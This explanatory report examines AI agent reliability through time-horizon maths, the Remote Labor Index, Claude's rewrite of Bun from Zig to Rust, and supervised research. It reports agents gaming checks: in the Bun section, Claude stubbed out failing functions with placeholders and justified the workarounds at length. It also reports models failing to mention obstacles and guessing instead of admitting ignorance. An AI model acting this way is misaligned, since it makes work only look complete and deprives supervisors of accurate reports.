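For AI agents k is about 0.6, where 1 would mean a constant risk. The difference is large for anyone who needs reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the two formulas give:

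| Success rate needed | Longest task, constant risk | Longest task, falling risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 90% | 1.8 hours | 31 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 37 seconds |

The last row is mostly guesswork. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and, as Ord notes, gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. He concludes that nobody knows how long a task agents can do with 99% reliability, although much useful work needs at least that level of reliability.

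The same analysis found a different k for people, about 0.37. If a person and an AI agent have the same 50% horizon, the formula gives the person a 20% chance of success on a task ten times as long, and the agent 6%. On a task a tenth as long, the person has a 74% chance and the agent 84%. People seem to be less reliable than agents on short tasks but more likely to finish very long ones. That fits the critics' impression that agents need more correction as a project goes on, although the risk of failure per minute falls for both as they work.

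### Paid freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI created the Remote Labor Index to test agents on work that clients paid for. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, it contains 240 projects worth $144,000 in total. Scale says that the projects cover fields such as architecture, design and data analysis, and that the median one takes a professional about 11.5 hours and pays $200. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with a paid professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they rate the agent's work at least as good as the professional's.

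When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives later scores of 4.17% for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. The first result is now badly out of date as evidence that agents cannot do professional work, but the best agent still fell short on nearly three projects in five.

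The score doesn't show how much help those projects would have needed, because a project counts as a failure whether it would have taken ten minutes of changes or a fresh start to satisfy the client.

Opus 4.6's performance depended heavily on the kind of work. It completed about one in 24 freelance projects. Its time horizon on METR's tasks was about 12 hours, so it should have completed roughly half of the projects if they were like those tasks. Many freelance projects involve images, sound or three-dimensional designs, and the agent has no automatic test for whether a drawing looks wrong.

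The research group Epoch AI tested six models on office tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Rewriting Bun

The best-documented large project done by agents is the rewriting of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. Bun had 535,496 lines of code in the programming language Zig, and memory errors kept causing crashes. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator and an Anthropic employee, used Claude to translate it into Rust, a language that prevents many such errors. The work took 11 days, with up to about 64 copies of Claude running at once. At Anthropic's public prices it would have cost about $165,000.

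Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that he spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and that Claude turned the discussion into a guide. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. For most of the 11 days he monitored the agents and read their output. When something went wrong, he usually changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

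Two minutes into the full run, the copies began to interfere with each other's unsaved work, so Sumner had Claude rewrite the instructions to forbid the commands responsible. Later, he asked for all the code to compile, or translate into a working program. Claude replaced some of the functions that caused errors with empty placeholders and wrote long comments explaining why its workarounds were acceptable. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

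Most of the checking didn't need a person. Two other copies of Claude reviewed every piece of code. They saw only the changes and were told to assume the code was wrong. Bun also had a test suite with more than a million checks that didn't depend on the language Bun was written in. In two days, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23. Before accepting the new version, Sumner confirmed that the agents hadn't skipped or deleted any tests.

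The rewrite still introduced 19 known faults, all since repaired. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. One such line both checked a value and updated a list. It ran normally in Zig, but Rust removed the whole line from the finished product. The reviewing agents were looking for differences between the old code and the new, so they could easily miss such lines.

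Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Eleven days of one person's time is about a hundredth of that, not counting later repairs. But Sumner had created Bun and knew which mistakes to look for. The developer Simon Willison calls the project "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering" (Willison (2026)), which credits Sumner's work as well as Claude's. The new program was also unusually easy to check, because the old one already defined what it should do.

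Claude still works on Bun, and people review the fixes it proposes. Sumner reports that testing software now runs around the clock, feeding generated inputs to the parts of Bun that read formats such as JavaScript and CSS. The software automatically sends any bugs it finds to Claude, which reproduces them and proposes fixes. Claude had proposed about 15 fixes this way by July 2026.

### Research under supervision

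AI companies are giving agents a growing share of their own research, where there is no older program to check the results against. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it is weaker evidence than a count by outsiders would be.

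METR had unusual access to Anthropic's internal information for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so readers cannot check how METR reached its conclusions. In a separate evaluation, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

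In September, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy systems. In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported OpenAI's figures for agents working without help. They completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks involving the software that runs trained models.

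Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such figures contradict METR's trend. Naam compares an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading models in September with a horizon of about 12 minutes in OpenAI's internal results, which is 133 times shorter. The exact ratio means little because the 26.7 hours is extrapolated from another index of AI ability, not measured by METR. But METR's own warnings about tidy tasks give reason to expect a gap in this direction.

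The twelve-minute figure can be reconciled with completing nearly half of all tasks that take two to four hours. Under Hamilton's formula, an agent that completes 46% of three-hour tasks reaches 80% reliability only on tasks of about 22 minutes. The same agent can therefore save a researcher hours on one task and still need checking on a short one.

### Failures that users can't see

Supervision is easiest when failures are obvious, as when a program crashes. Users get no such warning when a system confidently reports success despite a fault. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that its new GPT-6.2 models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

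Suppose an agent has to summarise twelve months of sales and cannot find the file for March. It might write a good summary of the other eleven months without mentioning that March is missing. Every sentence could be true, and a manager who read only the summary would have no reason to suspect a gap. To catch the omission, someone has to compare the summary with the files, which uses up some of the time the agent saved.

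Guessing causes the same difficulty with questions of fact. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. In autumn 2026 the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, both at maximum effort, but only 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

Two models that each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly can need very different amounts of checking. If the first guesses on 59% of the other 40, it gives about 24 wrong answers, or 28% of all its answers. If the second guesses on only 4% of them, it gives one or two wrong answers, or about 3% of its total.

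Systems built from language models therefore don't inevitably guess often. Reliability also has several parts, and a system can do well on one and poorly on another. GPT-6.2 Astra guessed often in this test but cheated least in Gray Swan's tests of agents.

### Does needing review count against intelligence?

Needing review doesn't show that a system lacks intelligence, because skilled people need it too. Journals send papers to referees, and software companies have a second engineer read each change. The skilled professionals who attempted METR's tasks failed some of them, and nobody succeeded on a few. People wrote and reviewed the old version of Bun, but it still had 128 bugs that the first Rust release fixes.

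Critics can fairly object to the kind of correction Claude needed in its work on Bun. A competent engineer would already know that replacing a function with an empty placeholder doesn't fix it. But Sumner had to explain this only once for all the copies working on the problem, and the work then continued for days. Claude needed frequent supervision by the standards of a senior engineer, but not constant supervision.

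After being corrected, an employee usually remembers the mistake on the next project, but a model's later runs will repeat it unless someone, or the agent itself, writes the lesson into instructions that those runs will read. Also, when one engineer misunderstands a rule, colleagues may notice, but 64 copies of the same model may all misunderstand it in the same way. Both are good reasons to supervise an agent more closely than a person who makes the same number of mistakes.

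Good workers also know when to ask for help. A junior doctor who calls a senior colleague about the right patients needs less supervision than one who makes slightly fewer mistakes but never calls. By this standard, current agents' error rates matter less than their failures to report obstacles and their confident guesses, because the supervisor then has to find out where they needed help.

People need to do less work to get a given result with newer AI systems, at least on some tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which people had eight hours to speed up a program that trains models. Each person was randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight. However, a computer can check whether a program runs faster, so this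 was the kind of task on which agents already need the least help.
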